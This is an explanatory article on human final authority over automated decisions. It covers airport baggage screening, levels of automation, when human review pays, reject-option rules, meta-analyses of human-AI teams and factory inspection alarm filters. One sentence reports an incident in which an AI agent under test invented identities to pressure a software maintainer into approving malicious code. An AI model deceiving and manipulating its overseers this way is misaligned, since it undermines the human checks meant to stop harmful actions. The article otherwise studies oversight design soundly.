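# Human final authority over automated decisions in high-stakes systems

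## The places a person can hold in an automated decision

Human final authority over an automated system means that the system's output takes effect only if a person allows it. The system may inspect a weld, scan a suitcase or propose a target, but a person decides whether to act on the result. Engineers, psychologists and lawyers also call this human oversight, human control or a human in the loop, and they discuss it mostly for work in which a wrong output can injure people or cause irreversible damage.

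The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a person formerly carried out. In practice, a machine rarely takes over a whole function. People can keep some steps and give up others, and which steps they keep matters a great deal.

### From the scan to the opened bag

In airport baggage screening, a computed tomography (CT) scanner sends X-rays through a bag, and a computer turns them into a three-dimensional image. Because the scanner cannot detect explosives directly, software estimates the material properties of the items in the image and compares them with criteria that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has defined for explosives. Those criteria are imperfect, according to a National Academies report on these machines. Lawrence Livermore National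 Laboratory says the detection algorithm has only two possible outputs, alarm and non-alarm.

The software needs a cut-off to turn an estimate into an alarm. In the simplest design, it reduces the comparison to a single score for how closely an item resembles an explosive, and raises an alarm whenever the score passes the cut-off.

After an alarm, an officer still has to decide what to do with the bag. According to TSA's *Computed Tomography*, the scanner's image at passenger checkpoints can be viewed from every side, and officers inspect a bag that requires further screening. The chain therefore runs from sensor reading to score, alarm, officer's decision and action, which is opening the bag or handing it back. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on much the same separation between prediction, recommendation, decision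 and execution in AI agents, where these steps easily merge.

The officer decides only about bags that trigger an alarm. When it installed new scanners at an airport in Rhode Island, the TSA (2020) announced that only items that trigger an alarm would need additional inspection. The lane therefore has two default actions, which are what the system does when no person answers. A bag that triggers an alarm waits for an officer, and any other bag goes on to the aircraft. Whoever set the alarm threshold has largely decided about those other bags in advance.

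### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A detector can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm, reporting a target or fault that is not there, or it can miss one that is. How often each error occurs in practice depends on the detector and on the base rate, the share of cases in which a target or fault is present.

Take 1,000,000 bags, of which 100 contain a threat, and a scanner that raises an alarm for 90% of the threats (its hit rate) and for 5% of the harmless bags (its false alarm rate). These are round numbers for the arithmetic, not measurements of a real machine. The scanner catches 90 threats and misses 10. It also raises an alarm for 5% of 999,900 harmless bags, which makes 49,995 false alarms. An officer therefore faces 50,085 alarms, of which 90 are true, or about 1 in 556. That share is the positive predictive value. With *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit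 rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, it is

*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first. Raising the scanner's hit rate to 100% would barely help the officer, since only 1 alarm in 501 would then be true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%. The base rate has as strong an effect. On a production line where 1 part in 100 is defective, a detector with the same 90% and 5% rates would raise 58,500 alarms per million parts, of which 9,000, or roughly 1 in 6.5, would be true. An "accuracy" figure from one setting is therefore a poor guide to how people should treat an alarm in another.

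Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other. Suppose that a higher threshold gives the same scanner an 80% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and a lower one gives it 99% and 20%:

| Threshold | Threats caught | Threats missed | False alarms | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 80 | 20 | 9,999 | 1 in 126 |
| As above | 90 | 10 | 49,995 | 1 in 556 |
| Lower | 99 | 1 | 199,980 | 1 in 2,021 |

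Moving from the top row to the middle one adds about 4,000 false alarms for each additional threat caught, and moving from the middle row to the bottom one adds almost 16,700. No setting is correct on technical grounds alone, because the choice depends on how bad a missed bomb is compared with a few thousand needless searches, and only people can be held accountable for that judgment.

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. In the middle row, the scanner produces 50,005 wrong outputs: 49,995 false alarms and 10 misses. An officer who sees only alarmed bags and correctly clears every harmless one has a catch rate of 99.98% but catches none of the 10 missed threats. Because a single catch rate can hide the errors that matter, it needs to be calculated separately for false alarms and misses. The low positive predictive value also makes the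 reviewer harder to judge, because an officer who cleared every alarmed bag without looking would be right 99.8% of the time.

### Before, during and after the action

A person can stand at four points along such a chain, and the default action differs at each.

At an approval step, the system waits for a person to approve or reject its output, so an absent or undecided reviewer blocks the output. This is safe when the output is an order to detonate something, but dangerous when it is an order to close a leaking valve.

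With a veto window, an action goes ahead unless a person stops it within a limited time. The person can stop only that one action, and silence counts as consent. If a reviewer needs forty seconds to understand a case but has only thirty, the action can go ahead even if she would have stopped it once she understood the case.

Supervision means watching a system that is already running and stepping in when something looks wrong. The system carries on unless the supervisor intervenes. She often sees an action only after it has taken effect, when she can stop only what follows. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the resulting jobs as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Bainbridge (1983) noted the irony that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as a control system becomes more advanced, because the operator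 must still handle abnormal conditions. The supervisor also needs to be able to tell what condition the system is in. The FAA standard's minimum requirements include that the system keep the user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output, and that it report its own failure or degradation.

Review afterwards comes too late to stop an action, but the reviewer can reverse it if possible, compensate somebody if not, and prevent the next one. How useful this is depends on the detection delay, which is the time between the first wrong decision and somebody noticing, and on how many cases the system handles in that time. Operators can limit the number of cases by staged release, in which they apply a change to a small group first and widen it only if nothing goes wrong.

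Lawyers sort the positions in a similar way. In the seminar report *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden distinguishes four: approving an output ("in the loop"), monitoring with the possibility to intervene ("on the loop"), using a stop button, and examining a result after somebody has contested it. She adds that monitoring may cover every output or selected samples, and may be always required or start only when an affected person asks for it, differences that the loop terms leave out. A bank that promises "human review" of its automated refusals could mean that a person reads each refusal before it goes out, or only the few that customers complain about.

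### Approving, rejecting and halting

Job descriptions often use the word "control" for three different powers. The power to approve releases a single output, but a reviewer who can approve and has no accepted way to refuse can only delay. The power to reject blocks a single output and leaves the system running, so the next case gets the same treatment. If a scanner has drifted out of calibration and alarms on every jar of honey, an officer can reject each alarm and clear the jar, but this doesn't fix the scanner.

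The power to halt stops every output, correct or wrong. It is the only one of the three that works against a fault in the system itself, and it is the most disruptive to use. It also again raises the question of what should happen by default. When a supervisor switches off a scanner, bags must queue, go to a manual search or pass unscreened. Unless somebody has decided which beforehand, the supervisor has good reason to hesitate.

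Different people can hold the three powers, and in large organisations they usually should, because the officer at the belt sees single bags, while a technician with a month of data can see the machine drifting. Final authority, the power to decide whether an output takes effect, requires the power to approve and the power to reject, but not the power to halt. A reviewer can therefore have final authority over every case without being able to stop the machine.

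### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known classification of these arrangements, Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation, comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed ways for an operator at the surface to control a remote vehicle and its arms. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the levels were meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. The table below paraphrases the short version that Cummings (2014) reproduces in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* and adds a column for the default action.

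| Level | What the computer does | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Executes the suggestion if a person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a restricted time for a veto, then executes | The action goes ahead |
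| 7 | Executes, then always informs a person | The action has happened |
| 8 | Executes, and informs a person only if asked | The action has happened |
| 9 | Executes, and determines itself whether to inform anyone | The action has happened |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring people | The action has happened |

Cummings reads the scale as a measure of who has authority over the final decision. On that reading, the break lies between level 5, where the system needs a person's approval to act, and level 6, where it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. If the person doesn't respond, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

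The short version omits much of the original table. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, re-examined that table, which ran to three pages and split each level into functions: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. In the 1978 wording of level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The short version changes this to a restricted time, which might not be enough. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the original has no function for stopping, although level 6 assumes that the person can stop the action.

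Their larger complaint is that the levels do not form an ordered scale. If the computer filters the options and the person has no other way to know what exists, the filtering may affect the outcome more than the person's choice does, even though gathering options seems a lesser task than choosing among them. The same applies to the baggage lane, where an officer who decides freely about each alarm is working at level 4 or 5, but only on the fifty thousand bags that software has selected from a million. The table's original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and a lane consists of many such steps at different levels. Sheridan remarked that readers had taken the levels more seriously than he and Verplank expected. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, David Kaber of North Carolina State University has added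 that the levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) partly solved this problem by considering the level of automation separately for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. In the baggage lane, a machine does nearly all of the acquisition and most of the analysis, while an officer decides what to do about an alarmed bag and opens it by hand. An autopilot has a very different profile, which a single number from one to ten would conceal.

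Which stage a designer automates has measurable effects. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which thirty people performed a simulated control task. Automating the action stage improved performance while the automation worked but made recovery worse when it failed. This was a single laboratory task, so the result may not hold in airports or factories. It fits the wider claim of Parasuraman and colleagues that automation changes what people do instead of merely replacing it, so that a person who still makes the decisions but no longer carries them out may later decide less well.

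### A working definition of human oversight

Levels and stages describe who does what, but not whether the person's presence does any good. A more recent definition, which grew out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science, covers both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate work by people to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions indicate that they should. The work is often distributed across an organisation, and it is effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe.

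This definition of oversight is broader than final authority. It covers a radiologist who corrects one report in real time, a developer who sees a model drift over many cases and retrains it, and a compliance officer who orders the retraining. The developer works on a slower layer, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic, and the compliance officer works on yet another. The EU's AI Act uses "oversight" more narrowly. The definition is also stricter than final authority, because "deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned and trained somebody for the role, so an approval button shown to whoever is on shift would not qualify.

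In a talk included in the report by Langer and colleagues, Sarah Sterz and Markus Langer say that an effective overseer needs sufficient control over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. Each can fail separately. An officer who isn't allowed to open a bag lacks control. One who sees a red light but no image lacks access to the facts, and one who cares only about the length of the queue has the wrong intentions. A reviewer with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, has a milder form of the same problem. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can produce an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

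It is sensible to judge oversight by the harm it avoids, but this is hard to measure. An airport that misses ten threats in a million bags would need an enormous number of ordinary days to show that its officers had lowered the figure, so measurement usually relies on planted test cases or more common errors. Gaube and colleagues make the standard easier to apply by separating three forms of success, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder because the person must recognise a bad output from a system that appears to be working. The third form is synergy, in which the person overrides the system's errors and leaves its correct outputs alone, well enough that the two together do better than either would separately. A reviewer who catches many errors can still fall short of synergy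 by overturning too many correct outputs.

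## When a human decision reduces harm

An approval step is worthwhile only if the reviewer improves some outcomes enough to justify the review and the delay. The usual argument for requiring approval assumes that the machine makes errors, that a person can detect some errors the machine cannot, that the action has serious or irreversible consequences, that there is time to decide, and that someone must be accountable for the result. Each of these assumptions can be false in a particular setting.

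### Testing the premises

In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on review in fields such as patent examination, Naito (2026) points out that better accuracy doesn't reduce the number of failures if output grows faster than the error rate falls. A system that makes 10,000 decisions a year with a 1% error rate gets 100 of them wrong. If its error rate falls to 0.1%, and its owners therefore use it for a million decisions a year, it gets 1,000 wrong. There is then more harm to prevent in total, although each output a reviewer checks is less likely to contain an error.

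It is much less certain that a person can notice the machine's errors. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review article in a psychology magazine, reports that people struggle to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as AI systems become more advanced. Overseers also sometimes introduce errors into outputs that were accurate or fair. But the premise requires only that the person notices some of the machine's errors, not that she is better at the task overall.

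An approval step suits actions that nobody can undo, such as detonating a weapon. If a bank wrongly freezes an account, it can unfreeze it and pay compensation, so a quick appeal may do as much good as a check beforehand. Irreversibility also makes waiting more attractive, because a reviewer who withholds approval can usually still give it an hour later. This argument fails where delay does permanent damage, as when a stroke patient waits for treatment.

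A reviewer needs enough time for each case, and an organisation needs enough reviewers for all the cases. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a reprinted Financial Times column, describes military targeting in which machines multiply the number of potential targets while the time from detection to attack shrinks from hours to minutes or even seconds. Under Naito's inequality, the number of outputs multiplied by the reviewer time each one requires must not exceed the reviewer time available. At 2,000 outputs a day and three minutes each, the work takes 100 hours, or thirteen people on eight-hour shifts. Six people would have to leave more than half of the outputs unread or spend less than a minute and a half on each.

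Patent offices offer some evidence of what happens when reviewers have less time for each case. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotion reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and it applies best where anyone can submit material. A hospital that controls its own caseload may be able to keep up.

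Accountability is a different kind of reason for human approval, because having a person to blame doesn't by itself make wrong outputs rarer. An organisation could hold the person who deployed the system responsible instead of the person who approves each output. Accountability therefore supports having a responsible person, but not necessarily an approval step.

A workflow can include a person without reducing harm. The person may lack information or authority. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book on AI systems that write software, points out that the person may also arrive too late or have no practical way to check the work.

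### The cost condition

Apart from accountability, the premises fit into a single inequality. Compared with letting every output take effect, an approval step reduces the expected loss if

*p·c·H* > (1 − *p*)·*f·L* + *k*.

Human review reduces expected harm when *pcH* > (1 − *p*)*fL* + *k*. The left side is the expected harm that the reviewer prevents, where *p* is the probability that the machine is wrong, *c* is the probability that the reviewer catches an error, and *H* is the harm each catch avoids. The right side is the expected loss that review adds, where *f* is the probability that the reviewer rejects a correct output, *L* is the loss from each such rejection, and *k* is the burden of review and delay on every output, right or wrong.

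Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed an earlier criterion of this type in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. It uses expected values to choose between a person and a machine for detecting failures, given how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, the costs and benefits of the decisions, and the prior probability of failure. An approval step uses both, with the person reviewing the machine's outputs, so *c* and *f* have to describe how the reviewer performs on those outputs.

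Suppose, for illustration, that the reviewer rejects 2% of correct outputs, each of these rejections loses $500, and each review costs $5.

| Machine's error rate *p* | Catch rate *c* | Harm *H* | Harm prevented per output | Cost per output | Does the step pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 100,000 | 600 | 14.9 | Yes |
| 1% | 60% | 1,000 | 6 | 14.9 | No |
| 0.01% | 20% | 100,000 | 2 | 15.0 | No |

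The reviewer performs equally well in the top two rows, and only the stakes differ. With this machine and this reviewer, human review becomes worthwhile when a wrong action costs about 2,500.

In the bottom row the stakes are high again, but the machine makes a hundredth as many errors and the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. Most of the change comes from the better machine. Even with the catch rate still at 60%, the reviewer would have prevented only 6 per output. She would have prevented 200, far more than the step costs, if her catch rate had fallen to 20% but the machine had stayed the same. In practice the error rate and the catch rate may well fall together, because people who almost never meet an error tend to stop looking for one. At the values in the bottom row, a wrong action would have to cost about 750,000 for the step to cover its own cost.

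The inequality compares review only with letting everything through, but an organisation can also choose not to use the machine. In the top row, each unreviewed output has an expected harm of 1,000, while blocking it forgoes 495. Blocking every output would therefore save 505 per output without a reviewer. The reviewer saves 585, only 80 more. If her catch rate fell below about 52%, the organisation would do better to switch the machine off, even though the approval step would still satisfy the inequality.

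The values of *H* and *c* are usually the hardest to obtain. Wrong actions with very large consequences are rare, so estimates of the damage can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which may change the answer. Expected value also treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 million as equivalent to a certain loss of 100. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other decision criteria, and an organisation that could not survive the worst outcome has a reason to pay for review even when the inequality does not hold.

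### Why the person and the machine must make different errors

The catch rate measures how well the reviewer performs when the machine is wrong, which can be very different from how well she performs overall. In-Mind gives the hypothetical example of an AI tool that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while doctors diagnose 80% correctly, and asks how often the doctors could tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones. The two accuracy rates aren't enough to work that out.

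Out of 100 patients, the tool gets 10 wrong and a doctor working alone gets 20 wrong. If the doctor's 20 errors include all 10 of the tool's, and she makes the same mistake in each, she cannot catch any of them. If the errors are independent, she correctly diagnoses 8 of the 10 patients the tool got wrong but misdiagnoses 18 of the 90 it got right. Always trusting herself when they disagree would fix 8 diagnoses and spoil 18, lowering accuracy from the tool's 90% to her own 80%. If she instead overrode the tool in 6 of those 8 cases and only 3 of the 18, accuracy would rise to 93%.

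For the doctor's decision to reduce harm, her errors must therefore differ from the tool's, and she must also recognise when to override it. She doesn't have to do this perfectly. If an undetected wrong diagnosis is far more harmful than an unnecessary second test, she can override the tool too often and still reduce harm.

People are most likely to make different errors from a machine when they have different evidence. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, explains that some cases remain ambiguous however much training data a model has. One reason is that the inputs don't determine the answer, for example because a relevant measurement is missing. A person who studies the same inputs faces the same ambiguity. An officer who opens a scanned suitcase doesn't, because she can see what the scanner could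 only estimate. When an organisation adds a reviewer, what she can find out for herself may therefore matter more than her experience.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

Where reviewing everything costs too much, it may still pay to review the cases in which the machine is likely to be wrong. If the machine attaches its own probability of error *q* to each output, the cost condition applies to each output separately. Solving it for *q* gives a cut-off, and a case is worth reviewing if *q* exceeds

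(*fL* + *k*) / (*cH* + *fL*).

In the example where reviewing every output cost more than it prevented, each error did 1,000 in harm and reviewers caught 60% of errors. With those figures, reviewing an output is worthwhile only if its chance of being wrong is above about 2.5%. Suppose that a tenth of the outputs have a 9% chance of being wrong and the rest have about a 0.1% chance, so the average is still 1%. Reviewing one of the doubtful outputs prevents 54 in expected harm and costs 14.1, while reviewing one of the others prevents less than 1 and costs 15.

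C. K. Chow worked out the classic rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case, meaning decline to classify it and pass it to a person or a further test, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a correct answer 0 and a rejection *d*. If the machine gives its most probable answer, the expected penalty is 1 minus the probability of that answer. Rejecting is better whenever this exceeds *d*, so the machine should answer only if the probability is at least 1 − *d*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of two possible answers and a rejection penalty of 0.2. The machine answers if one of them has a probability above 80%, whether that is 88% or 96%, and otherwise rejects the case.

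Chow's rule treats the cost of a rejection as fixed, whatever the person then does with the case. If the person is perfect, with *c* = 100% and *f* = 0, the cut-off above reduces to *k*/*H*, which is Chow's *d*. In the example, this lowers the cut-off from 2.5% to 0.5%. An organisation that assumes perfect reviewers would therefore send them many cases where the reviewers' mistakes and time outweigh the harm they prevent.

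A more serious weakness is that the rule relies on the machine's probabilities. Hendrickx and colleagues note that the rule assumes these are the true probabilities, and that it is not appropriate when a system estimates them from data, as practical systems do. If the machine assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, the case never reaches a person.

AI systems can often be wrong while reporting high confidence. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) asked AI chatbots for legal conclusions and for their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. Wrong conclusions with a confidence of 9 or more made up 6.7% of all cases for ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, 15.0% for Perplexity AI and 31.7% for Meta AI. If only answers with a confidence below 9 had gone to a lawyer, the lawyer would have reviewed none of these errors. Self-reported confidence is a crude measure but easy for an organisation to adopt,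 and the paper doesn't present the result as a formal test of calibration.

Unfamiliar inputs cause a similar problem. A model trained only to separate good welds from bad ones generally doesn't measure whether a new image resembles its training images. It may classify a photograph from a broken camera as good or bad with high confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish these novel cases from ambiguous ones and describe separate detectors that compare each input with the training data. Such a detector can send an unfamiliar case to a person even when the classifier's confidence is high. It doesn't help when the classifier is wrong with high confidence about a case that resembles the training data.

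An organisation can measure how many errors a confidence rule misses if it also checks some confident outputs. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies AI models that grade other models' answers, counts the errors each grader makes when it is at least 90% confident. If these are a small share of all its errors, most of its errors occur at lower confidence, where the rule can send them on for review. A low count can mislead, because a grader that is rarely confident makes few confident errors but leaves most of the work to someone else. The paper's tests also do not model what happens when the cases change after the threshold is set.

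Even a well-chosen queue of doubtful cases doesn't guarantee better results. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) took a model that labels the sentiment of a text towards a named person or organisation, and passed its least confident answers to a second judge. The improvement was much smaller than a perfect judge would have achieved on the same cases, and sometimes the results got worse. The second judge was another model, so the experiment doesn't measure human reviewers. But it does separate finding the machine's errors from knowing the correct answers, and a human approval step involves both.

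### What experiments on people and AI found

The best-known attempt to measure the combined effect is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The researchers registered their method in advance, screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which provided 370 measurements of effect. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results bear closely on final authority.

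The measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference in average performance divided by the spread of individual results, corrected for small samples. The combination performed better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The latter figure was −0.27 for tasks in which people chose between fixed options, which are the closest to approving or rejecting.

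The averages combine two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the combination reached 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone. In classifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the combination reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the earlier example of the doctor, who gains only if she knows when to overrule the AI.

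These results are a serious objection to adding a person by default. They are weaker evidence about harm, because most performance measures don't weight errors by their consequences. In the top row of the cost table, the machine alone is right 99% of the time. With the reviewer, 0.4% of outputs are errors that she missed and 1.98% are correct outputs that she rejected, so the share of right decisions falls to 97.6%. An experiment that scored accuracy would record a loss, although the reviewer prevents 600 in harm per output at a cost of 14.9. A reviewer can also raise accuracy while preventing little harm, if she corrects many trivial errors but misses a serious one.

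"The better of the two" is also a demanding comparison, since an organisation may not know in advance whether the person or the machine will do better on its cases. The experiments varied so much that the average poorly predicts the result in any one workplace. Vaccaro and colleagues add that the configurations researchers choose to study may not represent practice outside the laboratory.

The experiments were also mostly about older, non-generative systems. The same team has since repeated the study for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search for papers, select them and extract the numbers. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the first study. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35).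 The second figure is based on only 171 effects from 54 experiments, because few studies also tested the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, it shrinks to −0.20.

More capable systems have therefore not removed the problem, at least in the published experiments. In the later analysis, combinations did better, relative to the better of the person or the AI alone, when the two handled different parts of the task than when both worked on all of it. The 2024 study suggested the same, but only three of its experiments assigned the parts in advance. Neither result shows that dividing the work causes the improvement, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

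The automated method has its own weaknesses. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent agreed with 90% of the decisions in the first screening and 83% in the full review, and it found no errors in the figures extracted from a sample of 30 papers.

### Petrov and other famous rescues

Many people know the argument for human final authority through the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches, when it reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental ballistic missile, and then four more. Petrov suspected a false alarm and, against protocol, waited for corroborating evidence instead of immediately passing the warning up the chain of command. No such evidence arrived. The system had mistaken sunlight on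 high clouds for missiles.

Most of the premises held that night. The machine was wrong, the possible harm was enormous, and Petrov had at least a few minutes to think. He could also draw on knowledge that the satellites didn't provide. He later explained that he did not expect an American first strike to begin with only five missiles. However, he didn't have final authority over a launch. He could only withhold a warning, and it is impossible to know whether others would have acted on it. In January 1995, a Norwegian and American research rocket put Russian nuclear forces on high alert for about eight minutes before they stood down.

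Petrov's decision is good evidence that a person can catch an error of this kind, but poor evidence of how often people do. An officer who dismissed every missile warning without checking it would also have had an excellent record, because no such attack ever came. If the missiles had been real, the same decision could have been catastrophic.

Stories of this kind are also a biased sample. People retell cases in which someone stopped a disaster, but seldom those in which a reviewer correctly approved an output or needlessly rejected one. A reviewer who approves an error may appear in an accident report, but much of the report is about the machine, the training or the management. Even a successful rescue can stay secret. Petrov's became widely known only after his former commander, Yuri Votintsev, described it in memoirs published in 1998. In a recent example, the UK's AI Security Institute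 (AISI) disclosed in its *Incident Report* in August 2026 that a human maintainer of a public software project had refused malicious code from an AI agent under test, even though the agent had invented identities to press for approval.

When a reviewer catches an automated system's error, the organisation learns of one success but not how many errors there were to catch. To calculate the share that reviewers catch, it would have to count every wrong output that reached them, including those they approved and nobody noticed. Needless rejections are often even harder to count, because the rejected action never takes place. If a loan officer refuses a loan that the system recommended, nobody finds out whether the customer would have repaid it.

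## Factories: checking inspection alarms and stopping the line

Factories can come closer to counting the errors that reach human reviewers than missile warning systems can, where nobody can count them. A production line creates ordinary faults every day, and the factory has records of both the inspection machine's results and the operator's decisions. Those records leave out any fault the machine missed, because the operator never looked at it.

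### From the camera to the repair bench

On a modern circuit board assembly line, one machine prints small deposits of solder paste, another places components on them, and an oven melts the solder. Cameras then photograph the board for automated optical inspection (AOI). *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Software turns the images into physical measurements, such as how far a component has shifted or rotated, and compares each measurement with a range set by a test engineer. If every measurement is within range, the board moves to the next process step. Otherwise, the machine raises an alarm and the board goes to a manual inspection station, where an operator decides whether the defect is real.

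*Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) uses data on nearly 6 million soldered pins from a production line where one operator labels each pin that triggers an alarm as good or bad, and a second operator then inspects the bad ones. If every alarm on a board was false, the board goes back to the line. A board with a real defect is repaired, or scrapped if the repair would cost more than the board is worth.

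The operator has final authority only over boards that trigger an alarm. She sometimes clears a real defect, so fewer defective boards would leave the factory if it scrapped every board with an alarm. The factory accepts some additional defects because her review saves good boards. Under the cost condition, clearing a real defect counts as rejecting a correct output, which is the more expensive mistake here.

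### Why most alarms are false

Test engineers set the ranges conservatively because a defective board that continues down the line can disrupt later production steps or fail after reaching a customer, whereas a needless check takes some of an operator's time.

A low false-alarm rate per joint can still send most good boards to the operator, because each board has many joints. Suppose a board has 2,000 soldered joints, the machine raises a false alarm on 1 in 2,000 good joints, and 1 joint in 100,000 is defective. Even if the machine catches every defect, the average board produces one false alarm and 0.02 true ones. About 98% of the alarms are then false, and 63% of good boards go to the operator, although the machine judges 99.95% of joints correctly.

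Ordinary variation also causes false alarms. Surface texture, lighting that changes between shifts and small differences in position can each push a good part out of range (Yadav, 2026, *Reducing False Rejects Without Adding Line Complexity*). Widening the range removes these alarms but lets more real defects pass. Yadav, who works for the inspection company SwitchOn, recommends a model that learns normal variation from images of good parts. A reader of the article objected that the underlying fault is often an inspection process that isn't in statistical control, and that a learned model would also struggle with conditions outside its training data.

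Vendors' figures for the share of alarms that are false vary widely. Cogiscan's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Reduce AOI False Calls and Manual Verification*, sponsored content for a product that filters alarms, gives 30% to 80%, based on discussions with customers. Siemens' *When automated processes actually slow down production*, which promotes a similar product, gives up to 95%. Neither company describes how it measured these figures. Both are shares of alarms, not boards, so at 95%, only 5% of alarms identify real defects (a positive predictive value of 5%).

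Pfab and Rothering used a public production dataset, and their code is also public. About 99% of the alarms in the dataset were false. Both work for Siemens, so this isn't an independent measurement, and one dataset can't represent the whole industry. They also found that none of four earlier studies of the problem had published its data, so outsiders have little to test the vendors' ranges against.

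Siemens warns that operators who face many false alarms can develop alarm fatigue and make more mistakes. It estimates a 30% chance that an operator misses a real error, but doesn't explain how it got that number. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026), a paper on industrial inspection, warns that excessive false rejects reduce operators' confidence. Experiments on ignored alarms in other settings make it plausible that false alarms lead operators to miss more real errors, but they don't support any particular figure.

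### A second model that clears alarms first

Some factories now put a second model between the inspection machine and the operator. The model clears alarms it classifies as false and sends the rest to the operator. Cogiscan reports that a major European manufacturer reduced manual verification by up to 60% this way. The user sets how confident the model must be to clear an alarm, but no operator re-checks what it clears, so the model has final authority over those circuit boards.

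If the model clears a real defect, the board continues without anyone having looked at the alarm. Pfab and Rothering call this a slip, and they describe such a model by two numbers:

volume reduction = false alarms cleared / all false alarms

slip rate = real defects cleared / all real defects that raised an alarm

Overall accuracy is nearly useless here. In their test, a dummy model that declared every alarm false was 99.2% accurate, although it let every defect through. The F1 score, which weights the hit rate and the positive predictive value equally, is better, but they calculated that a model can score 0.995 and still fail their requirements. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection* cites a filter that raised an F1 score from 46% to 78%, but that gain doesn't show how many real defects the filter removed. The paper cautions that filtering too aggressively may suppress real defects.

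Pfab and Rothering required a volume reduction of at least 40% and a slip rate of at most 1%, which they consider realistic for a shop floor. They sorted the alarms by date, built their models on the older half and kept a random fifth of that half for testing. Two models met both requirements on average over ten runs. They then applied these models to the newer half in five consecutive slices to simulate use in the factory.

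| Model | Slip rate in the test | Slip rate later | Volume reduction in the test | Volume reduction later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced random forest | 0.8% | 5.3–9.4% | 79.7% | 41.5–78.0% |
| Random forest | 1.0% | 10.2–15.0% | 89.7% | 39.7–76.0% |

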